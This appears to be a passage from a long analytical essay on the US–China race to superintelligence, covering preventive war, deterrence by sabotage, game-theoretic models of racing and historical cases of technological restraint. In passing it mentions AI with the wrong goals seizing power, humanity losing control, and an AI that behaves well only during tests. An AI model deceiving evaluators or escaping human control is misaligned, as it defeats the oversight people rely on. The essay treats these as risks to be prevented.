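On those assumptions, an American project would threaten to leave China defenceless. Chinese leaders would therefore have a reason to stop it before it succeeded, with cyberattacks or by bombing data centres and chip factories. They might hope that a limited attack would not lead to nuclear war. Americans have already given them cause for alarm. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei, in a 2024 essay, called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". China could also try to steal the research. If security were poor, the United States would lose its lead. Better security would make theft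 harder but an attack more likely.

The United States could avoid this danger if China didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then China would not be racing for it. The United States could try to work in secret, but the data centres, power supplies and staff involved would be very hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it still hoped to win, but then the race would be so close that neither country would have time for safety.

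Losing control of an AI able to defeat every army would also be especially bad. Even a controlled superintelligence would threaten democracy in the country that built it. The few people in charge of it, whether in a company or in the security services, would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens and could carry out a coup. Amodei shares part of this worry. The Decoder reports that he fears too few "fingers on the button", meaning that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

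A supporter of racing can reply that courts, elections and a free press would make an American victory safer than a Chinese one. That is probably true at the start of the race, but the project would move fast and in secret, which is how a government escapes those checks.

### If superintelligence is less decisive

Katzke and Futerman say that their argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is conditional. If AI improves gradually, other countries can keep up and nobody gains a decisive advantage. China would then have much less reason to attack an American project, but the United States would also have much less reason to race.

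Their argument doesn't cover a middle case, in which AI makes the leader much richer and its armed forces much better without threatening anyone's nuclear deterrent. Falling behind would harm a country, as it harmed the Soviet Union in computing, but the leader's rivals would hardly start a war over it. A country could sensibly compete for that kind of lead, and Katzke and Futerman allow for this by distinguishing a general technological advantage from a race to superintelligence. But such a lead can't justify a serious risk of extinction, because countries survive being poorer and weaker than a rival.

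Some of the dangers would remain even if the prize were smaller. A mistaken fear of being overtaken could still start a war. A group also needs much less power to seize its own government than to disarm a nuclear state, so an AI too weak to give the United States dominance over China might still enable a coup in Washington.

### What racing adds to the danger

Rendall and colleagues name three risks of a race. A rival may win it, the competition may cause a war, or humanity may lose control of AI. People who argue for racing often overlook the first risk. They compare an American victory with a Chinese one, but the actual choice is between a race the United States might lose and a situation where there may be no race.

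War could also start in ways other than a deliberate attack on data centres. Armed forces that fear being too slow may let AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. A country might also enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its military networks, so both sides would expect to win. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

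Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to a preventive attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over a computing project that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and leaders might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

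*Against racing to AGI* has a longer list of catastrophes, by which it means events about as bad as the deaths of at least 100 million people. AI with the wrong goals might take power, or a small group might use obedient AI to do so. A country might start a war to prevent a rival from getting AGI. Rapid disruption might wear down institutions until they collapse, or people might gradually hand over so much to AI that they could no longer take it back. These risks add up. If there were five independent risks of 3% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

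1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14

or about 14%. The real risks aren't fully independent, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge, since AI that reliably obeys people is less likely to rebel but easier to misuse.

Racers often rely on progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their makers intend. But alignment addresses only the danger of AI with the wrong goals. Preventing a war or a coup also takes laws, treaties and public debate, which faster computers do little to speed up.

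One good argument against slowing AI is that it might slow safety work too, because researchers may learn how to align powerful AI mainly by studying it or using it as an assistant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that even then, if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before the next one replaces it, so they learn less at every level of capability.

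Their argument is weakest on the baseline, because many of these risks exist at any speed and racing adds only the part that a slower pace would remove. They also concede that most of the risks remain if a rival races alone, and they take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. Whether restraint makes sense then depends on how each side expects the other to respond, which is a question for game theory.

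### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a way for rivals to restrain each other without trust. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each country would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence, starting with covert sabotage, moving to open cyberattacks if that failed, and bombing data centres only as a last resort. Governments would have little reason to try to build superintelligence, because each would expect its own project to fail.

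The proposal has an advantage over a treaty because it needs no signatures. It also weakens the stakes premise, because if sabotage works, a country that falls behind can still stop the leader from dominating it, which makes second place less dangerous than racers fear.

Critics doubt that a standoff based on deterrence would stay stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the leading projects to become much harder to hack, which could leave missiles as the only credible threat. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous system was inside. Deterrence also works only if each side believes the other will act, and according to Rendall and colleagues, several analysts doubt that either the United States or China would attack a nuclear power over AI. Better chips and methods would eventually let developers do without huge data centres, so even a stable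 standoff would probably be temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think it might buy time for safety work, but they can't say whether a standoff or a race would be more likely to end in nuclear war.

### Spending a lead on safety

The best reply to these criticisms is that safety is a reason to be ahead. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a "healthy lead" so that it could "cash in" part of that lead when the danger was greatest, pausing to work on alignment while its rivals were still behind. He also hoped the United States could use its strength to set up an international safety regime.

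For this to work, the lead has to last at least as long as the necessary safety work, and nobody knows how long that work will take. The leader also has to know how far behind its rivals are, keep them from stealing its models, and recognise the danger in time. Recognising the danger is hard if the leader's own AI behaves well only during tests.

Racing also leaves less time for safety research before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose that at full speed the United States reaches a dangerous level of AI in 36 months with a lead of 12 months, and at a moderate pace in 60 months with a lead of 3. If it uses its whole lead for safety research, racing gives it 9 more months to work on the most dangerous systems but 24 fewer months of earlier work. Racing is the better choice only if a month of work during the lead is worth more than about 2.7 earlier months (24/9). Aschenbrenner could argue that it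 is, because researchers would have the dangerous systems in front of them and much better AI to help. But the calculation assumes that China doesn't speed up in response, which would shorten the lead.

The rival would also have to let the pause happen. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that China would not attack first, and that Washington could then either pressure it into an agreement or disarm it with acceptable losses. Chinese leaders who saw a decisive American advantage coming might attack before the United States gained it.

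Finally, whoever holds the lead has to be willing to give some of it up. A leading company may have American competitors only weeks behind, however far behind China is. A leading government has to care about alignment, and Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern for it while seeking "global AI dominance". A government willing to give up some of its lead could say in advance how many months it would give up and what test result would make it stop.

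## When is racing the rational choice?

A government deciding how much of its lead to give up for safety has to consider what its rival would do, and the rival has to do the same. Game theory is the mathematics of choices like this, in which one side's best move may depend on the other's. People who think nobody can stop the AI race often use an idea from game theory and say that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. That claim rests on assumptions about how much each side values each outcome and how dangerous racing is. Under other assumptions, the two countries are in a different game, and in some games racing is a mistake.

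### Prisoners and hunters

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later named it. The police question two suspects in separate rooms. If both stay silent, both get short sentences. If only one talks, he goes free and his silent partner gets the longest sentence. If both talk, both get fairly long ones. Whatever the other does, each suspect does better by talking, which makes talking a dominant strategy. So two rational suspects both talk, and both spend longer in prison than if both had stayed silent.

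In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can go off alone and catch a hare. Half a stag is better than a hare, but a hunter who waits for the stag by himself goes hungry. Neither choice is dominant. A hunter who trusts his partner should wait for the stag, and one who doubts him should take the hare. The hunters may both wait for the stag or both take hares, and either outcome is stable because neither hunter gains by changing only his own choice. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium.

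In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking a promise to hold back, so the promise is worth little unless somebody can punish cheating. In a stag hunt, each side wants to keep the promise as long as it is confident that the other will.

The same weapon can produce both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, describes a hypothetical bomb that costs 1 to build and lets its only owner take 2 from the other side. A lone builder gains 1 and the other side loses 2, but if both build, each loses 1. These payoffs make building the bomb a prisoner's dilemma. If each side can retaliate, using the bombs is a stag hunt, because peace is better for both than striking first, but a side that expects an attack loses slightly less by striking before the enemy does.

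### One example, three games

Suppose that two states each choose to race or to hold. If both hold, each gets 3, in units of whatever its government cares about. A lone racer gets 4, and the state that held gets 1. If both race, each has an even chance of coming first, so each expects 2.5. But racing can also cause a catastrophe, which gives both states −20. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if one state races and *q* the risk if both do. The expected payoffs are:

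- for a lone racer, 4(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 4 − 24*p*
- for a lone holder, (1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 1 − 21*p*
- for each of two racers, 2.5(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 2.5 − 22.5*q*

| | *p* = *q* = 2% | *p* = *q* = 10% | *p* = 10%, *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lone racer | 3.52 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Lone holder | 0.58 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Both race | 2.05 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Best choice if the other holds | Race | Hold | Hold |
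| Best choice if the other races | Race | Race | Hold |

With a risk of 2%, racing is better whatever the other state does. Both states race and get 2.05 each, although each would get 3 if both held, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With a risk of 10%, a state should hold if the other holds and race if the other races, so this is a stag hunt. If a second racer doubles the risk from 10% to 20%, holding is better whatever the other state does, and a state that races harms itself as well as its rival.

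These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the real dispute is about the risks, which are all that differ between the columns. The rivalry is equally bitter in all three, and winning is worth the same. With these payoffs, racing against a state that holds makes sense only if *p* is below 1/24, or about 4%. When *p* is 10%, racing against a state that races makes sense only if *q* is below 16%.

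The risk with two racers, *q*, could easily be well above the risk with one, *p*. If each racer independently had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk with two would be 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Some people think only the first superintelligence will matter, because it could stop any later one. On that view, a second racer adds danger only by making both sides hurry. If it adds none, *p* equals *q*, and racing is always the better response to a rival who races.

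The rational choice depends on the payoffs as much as on the risks. If a catastrophe counted as −100, even a 2% risk would produce a stag hunt. If a lone racer got 10 instead of 4, racing while the other side held back would be the better choice at any risk up to 23%. Two racers with equal chances of winning would then expect 5.5 each before counting the risk, so at a low risk both would prefer the race to a mutual halt. Game theorists call this deadlock. It fits the position of Andreessen, who wants fast progress with or without a rival.

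Politicians who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma concede, as Andreessen would not, that both sides would be better off if both held back. That is a reason to seek an enforceable agreement, so their argument for racing still needs the premise that restraint is impossible.

### How much trust holding takes

In the stag hunt in the middle column, a state should hold if it thinks the other is at least 49% likely to hold. With a risk of 5% instead of 10%, the game is still a stag hunt, but the state would have to be at least 88% sure that the other will hold. So a stag hunt can be nearly as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma when the danger is only slightly greater than the temptation.

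A promise alone gives little of this confidence, because a state that plans to race would make the same promise as an honest state. It too wants the other side to hold, since it then gets 1.6 instead of 0.25. Each side therefore needs a way to check what the other is doing.

The philosophy teacher's post responds to two well-known defences of racing. Aschenbrenner doubted that any arms control deal on superintelligence could last, because one side could too easily break out and win. The commentator Hunter Ash argued that building AGI is the same act as "firing" it, unlike building nuclear weapons. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, he said, so deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

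In the post's model, that figure is right only if doom is no worse than victory is good. If doom is *k* times as bad as victory is good, a lone racer should expect to lose by racing once the risk of doom is above 1/(1 + *k*), which is 10% when *k* is 9. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, so the post concludes that by their own estimates a deal with China should be possible in principle.

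The post is right that how bad it is to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold, because a state deciding whether to break an agreement compares only the peace it has with the victory it might win. But it does affect how much trust a state needs. Suppose that in the middle column the loser gets −10 instead of 1. The game is still a stag hunt, but each state now has to be about 82% sure that the other will hold before it holds too. So fear of defeat can keep two states racing even if both would prefer to stop.

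Leaders' interests may also differ from those of their countries. One reader commented on the post that getting superintelligence soon could let a person in power live for a very long time instead of dying of old age. A leader who hoped for that would value winning more, and waiting less, than the citizens who share the risk.

### The critics' payoffs

Critics of racing also choose the payoffs they use. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the racers' view, in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the side that holds back gets 0. They lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks. Then they lower the lone racer's payoff to 3, because a winner might not be able to dominate anyone, and say that racing is no longer dominant.

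On those numbers, though, racing is never worse than holding. It earns the same 3 if the other side holds and 1 instead of 0 if the other side races, so a government with any doubt about its rival would still race. But the paper also argues that cooperation brings benefits of its own. If these make mutual restraint worth even slightly more than 3, the game becomes a stag hunt, and holding is the better choice when the other side holds. A small risk that a lone racer causes a catastrophe would have the same effect.

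Katzke and Futerman call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They score the outcome at 10 for each side if both cooperate, but only 2 for a state that races alone. The large difference reflects their belief that even a lone racer risks war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. They say a mild preference for mutual restraint would be enough, as long as both states have it. One state could then commit to holding back if the other does, which gives the other a reason to commit as well.

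All these examples treat the size of the prize and the size of the risk as separate numbers, but they may rise together. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the races for electricity, cars and computers made some inventors rich but hardly changed the balance of power. It predicts the same for AI unless there is an intelligence explosion, which is also when the danger of losing control is greatest. If this is right, a huge prize is unlikely to come with a tiny risk, which is the combination that makes racing most attractive.

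### Racing to the precipice

A real developer decides how much care to give up for speed, rather than simply racing or holding back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision with *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
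3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works.

The number *e* measures enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A team loses one point by being completely safe, so taking risks seldom changes the result when capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it often can when they range from 0 to 0.5.

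Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. Teams go on cutting safety until the gain, *εse*/*µ*, equals the loss, *ε*/*n*, which happens at

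*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If there are two teams and their enmity falls by half, they take full precautions and the danger disappears. Each team has made the best choice for itself in every one of these cases.

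Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that more information can increase the risk. For two bitter enemies with *µ* equal to 2, their formulas give no risk when neither team knows any capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both are public. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's strength is public, the leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind. The three authors call this an information hazard, meaning that people would be safer not knowing.

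Public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge when teams are less hostile and skill counts for little. With *e* and *µ* both at 0.5, the risk for two teams is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

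The percentages depend on an arbitrary scale and aren't forecasts. The direction of each effect is more useful, and Armstrong and colleagues used these directions to recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. But the model assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome and that only the winner's precautions matter. An enmity of 1 is also an extreme assumption, because it means an American government would consider a working Chinese AI as bad as a disaster caused by its own AI.

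### What later models changed

In that model the highest score always wins, even by a hair's breadth. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete, and a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *d* is 0.5, the leader wins 62% of the time when *m* is 1 and 99% of the time when *m* is 10. A low *m* fits a technology that nobody yet knows how to build, and a high *m* fits an improvement on something that already exists.

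They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and they revised the earlier finding about information. When states learn each other's strength, they may discover that they are far apart, and so compete less, or that they are close, and so cut corners to win. The second effect is larger only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, risk is lower if both states' capabilities are public than if each knows only its own.

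Publishing that the gap with China is narrow is dangerous if a lead of a few months could decide who dominates the world. Otherwise, it should do more good than harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues also modeled races in which the loser affects safety, and found that the danger grows with the loser's share of that effect. Each state bears the burden of its own caution while both get the benefit, so both take too little care.

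Some related models cover the laggard, the country that is behind. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, the bargain needs no outside enforcer because neither side gains by breaking it. American chip controls are not part of such a bargain with China, because they withhold technology whether or not China holds back.

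RAND returned to its old game in 2025. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less weight to safety. The first country to build AGI gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If one accelerates and the other doesn't, the slower one still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If anyone accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added risk. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

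(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a stag hunt when *c* is larger. The left side is the extra chance of winning that a country gets by accelerating, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. If the slower country still wins 40% of the time and first place is worth 10 more than second, acceleration gains a country only 1, and any shared cost above that makes mutual restraint stable. People who talk about the race usually mention the size of the prize and forget to ask how much speed improves the odds of getting it.

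The model assumes the inevitability premise, that one of the two countries will build AGI, but the game can still be a stag hunt. Restraint in this model means a safer pace, so a country can believe that AGI is certain to arrive and still have good reason not to hurry. However, the model cannot produce the third column of the example, because a second accelerating country adds nothing to *c*. Abraham and her co-authors suggest relaxing that assumption in future work.

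### The wooden horse

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, has argued for years that AI is not clearly an arms race, because going fast may not be good even for those who do it. Many people reply that the companies are obviously racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) responds by comparing them to chess champions who play hard where all the prizes are for checkers. The champions are certainly playing chess, but that is a bad strategy because they aren't in a chess tournament.

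Her new image is of several cities, each rushing to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies drag one through theirs. A horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers. With AI, she writes, people can be fairly confident that the horse holds agents of some kind, but not that those agents are loyal. A city has no reason to want the biggest horse in its own square just because other cities are pulling theirs in.

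The difference matters because people use the word "race" to justify imposing great risks on others, and to justify giving up on coordination because they assume the other side is committed to winning. Grace points out that both justifications require the incentives to be those of a race, not just that people are racing. The example supports her, since two states that both race could be in the first column or the second, and an observer couldn't tell which from their behaviour.

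Her image does favour her side, because readers know that the Trojan horse was full of enemy soldiers. It shows that racing could be a mistake, but not how likely that is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can accept the whole argument and still want to race.

A more serious difficulty is that people act on what they believe the risk to be. Trump has called the companies' fears a hoax, and if he means it, the first column describes his choice whatever the true risk is. One such leader is enough to start a race. Suppose the American government puts the risk at 10%, while the Chinese government puts it at 2% and therefore races. If a second racer adds no danger, the United States does better by racing too, although it would have preferred that both countries hold back. It may also race if it only suspects that Beijing thinks the risk is small.

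This is a good answer to anyone who expects the actual danger alone to stop the race. It also implies that the racers may be wrong about their own interests. A mistake about risk can be easier to correct than a real conflict of interest, because an accident or a convincing experiment may change the racers' minds. By September 2026, several company leaders were asking for a slower pace.

### If the choice comes round again

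Rivals usually choose whether to race more than once. Companies release several models a year, and governments can change their policies. In a repeated game, a player can reward restraint and punish cheating, so two states may cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose the first column describes one round of a longer contest, ignoring that a catastrophe would end it. Both states hold back until one races, and then both race in every later round. The state that races first gains 0.52 in that round but loses 0.95 in each later one. Racing first is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of each further round is below about 35%.

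The threat of punishment sustains cooperation only if the contest has no known last round. Neither side can be punished later for cheating in a known last round, so each expects the other to cheat then. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. AGI might create a last round, because a country that won decisively could ignore any punishment. Abraham and colleagues therefore assume that AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round and ending the contest. They find that cooperation is easier to sustain when that chance is low, when the slower pace brings large benefits in the meantime, and when the prize for coming first isn't too large. The threat also works only if each country can detect cheating.

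The best time to agree on restraint may be while AGI still seems some way off, though that is also when leaders see the least need for it. Once they think the decisive round of the race is close, they have less reason to cooperate because less time remains to benefit from it.

Repeating the game doesn't always encourage cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a single round in which the United States and China would grow most by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike, each of which makes the competition worse. Cooperation can become possible when he also counts risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. As in the simpler models, the result depends heavily on how much danger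 the players think they share.

### The least cautious actor

Two players are easier to coordinate than ten. Suppose a developer has nine rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of holding. The chance that all nine hold is 39%. If one racer is enough to spoil the agreement and the payoffs are those of the middle column, the developer should race, even though it trusts each of its rivals. This is one reason it matters that very few companies can work at the frontier.

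Having many actors is dangerous even if none of them wants to beat the others. Suppose several well-meaning laboratories could each release a powerful system, and the release would do more harm than good. Each laboratory studies the question carefully but has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the release is safe. The chance of a harmful release is 10% with one laboratory, 41% with five and 65% with ten, because one mistake is enough. The most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone, and when a release is harmful, that laboratory's judgement is usually the most mistaken. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

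The curse is weaker if the laboratories have the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, since ten of them then behave more like one. Competition makes the curse worse, because believing that a system is safe lets a company go ahead and make money.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that an actor that learns all the others have decided against a step should treat their restraint as evidence that it has misjudged the risk. A company that followed this advice alone would lose ground to competitors that ignored it, so it would want a rule that binds them all. But if the rule requires everyone's consent, the most cautious actor decides for all, and one party's mistaken fear can keep a useful system from everybody.

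## Technologies that were delayed, limited or given up

A company might agree to slow down under a rule that also bound its competitors, but only if it expected them to follow the rule. The no-restraint premise is that they won't, because no agreement, law or voluntary limit can hold back a technology worth having. One clear counterexample would refute a claim this broad, so it matters what counts as one.

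A technology counts as a counterexample only if it was feasible, or nearly so, and somebody had a strong reason to pursue it. People must also have chosen to hold it back, rather than dropping it because it cost too much or didn't work. Airships don't meet this last condition, because people gave them up for aeroplanes, which were faster and safer. A temporary delay can count, since many people who want to restrain AI are asking for a delay of some years.

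### Two surveys of restraint

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas on the legal site Verfassungsblog, is based on a survey of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. By Maas's count, his list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more analysis. He used his own judgement to rate how strong the restraint was in each case and how far it applies to AGI.

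The causes he gives vary widely. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had banned them. Bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust", and Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

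Many of these cases would fail the test above. For example, nobody decided against the flying shuttle. Maas says that early electric cars lost to petrol cars because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but heavy batteries and short range mattered at least as much. He admits that the reasons for restraint are often hard to separate, and he finds real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion in only a few cases.

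He also argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because weapons that were built are better remembered than those that weren't. That is plausible, but a list of successes can't show how often restraint works without a count of the attempts that failed.

AI Impacts uses a stricter definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which covers cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked promising ones to study. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three candidates they had investigated by late 2023 (geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine) and about a dozen they had not.

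Geoengineering by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could stop or reverse global warming for $1–10 billion a year, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), and by mid-century the benefits might be about a thousand times the cost. Nobody has shown that it is safe, partly because climate scientists and environmental groups have opposed the research, so large countries hold back. The opposition weakened in 2006, when the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on the idea. Within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

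Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws several lessons from the three cases. Strong social norms can stop a company from doing something profitable, especially when the law supports them. Regulators get the blame if they approve something harmful but little credit if they approve something good, so they tend to refuse. Limits on using a technology also slow its development, because builders have fewer chances to learn. His main doubt is how strong the temptations were. Society would have gained from earlier vaccines or cleaner power, but it's unclear how much of that gain would have gone to the companies that held back.

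### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, after 25 years of work and just as it had reached fruition. He did so before any treaty required it and without waiting for the Soviet Union. *Biological warfare*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the United States destroyed its entire stockpile over the next three years. One official reason for ending the programme was that such weapons were unpredictable. Advisers had also argued that a cheap weapon of mass killing would mostly help poorer countries, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

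Britain had already proposed a worldwide ban on biological weapons in July 1969, and Nixon endorsed its principles in the same announcement. The resulting convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. Leitenberg (2014) testified to the US Congress, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, that American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a right to inspect sites from the British draft.

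At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme. It grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some factories could start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak. After a senior scientist defected in 1989, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times in little more than a year to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it but denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but when Leitenberg testified 22 years later, three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

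The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical evidence for the no-restraint premise. The Soviet Union signed a ban while preparing to break it, and kept up the deception for about twenty years. However, it gained little from the breach. Leitenberg says that its delivery systems couldn't reach the continental United States and that he found no evidence of a long-range missile carrying biological weapons. The United States never restarted its own programme.

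The convention also tested only a promise, because it gave nobody the power to check whether members kept it. It now has 189 member states but no organisation to enforce it, only a support unit that members voted in 2022 to enlarge from three staff to four, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Members are supposed to report on their laboratories every year, but the most reports submitted in any year is 113. Inspections might not have caught the Soviet programme, since the same equipment can make both vaccines and germ weapons. The United States still accuses North Korea of running an offensive programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025).

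### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them then, and nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

The first attempts to control nuclear weapons failed. In the 1946 Baruch Plan, the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled the technology everywhere. The Soviet Union refused because the Americans would have kept their bombs and knowledge in the meantime. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that rivals can't be expected to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. Congress also tried secrecy, passing a 1946 law that made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it. *An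 International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this law as a precedent for restricting AI research. But the law didn't stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949, with the help of spies.

Later efforts worked better. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised disarmament talks, a promise they have done little to keep. The United States protected many of its allies so that they wouldn't need their own bombs, and threatened to withdraw its support from South Korea and Taiwan when they tried to build them.

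Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries undertook or considered. Only ten countries have built a bomb, so by his figures about 70% of the programmes ended without one. Not all of those count as restraint, because some programmes were only considered, and force helped to stop others, such as Iraq's. But Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s even though it had the reactors and the scientists, and a hostile superpower nearby. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

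Restraint also had drawbacks. In the 1990s Ukraine handed over the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Moscow had controlled the launch codes, but many Ukrainians still regret giving up the warheads, and other governments have taken note of Ukraine's experience.

Kennedy's forecast may have been too high from the start. He was warning of what might happen unless governments acted, and they did, so nobody can say exactly how many countries would have built the bomb otherwise. Governments succeeded in limiting how many countries have nuclear weapons, but they did not prevent the weapons from being built. None of the five powers that had the bomb when the treaty opened for signature has given it up.

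### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol.

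The Montreal Protocol at first required its members to halve CFC production, and within a few years they strengthened it to require a complete phase-out. Members restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, which made staying out expensive. Richer members paid for poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the protocol, and production of the chemicals it covers has fallen by about 99%. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

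Scientists also caught the one large breach. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, began to rise around 2013 when they should have been falling. Using measurements from air monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using the chemical to make foam. Emissions fell sharply after the findings came out and the Chinese government took action.

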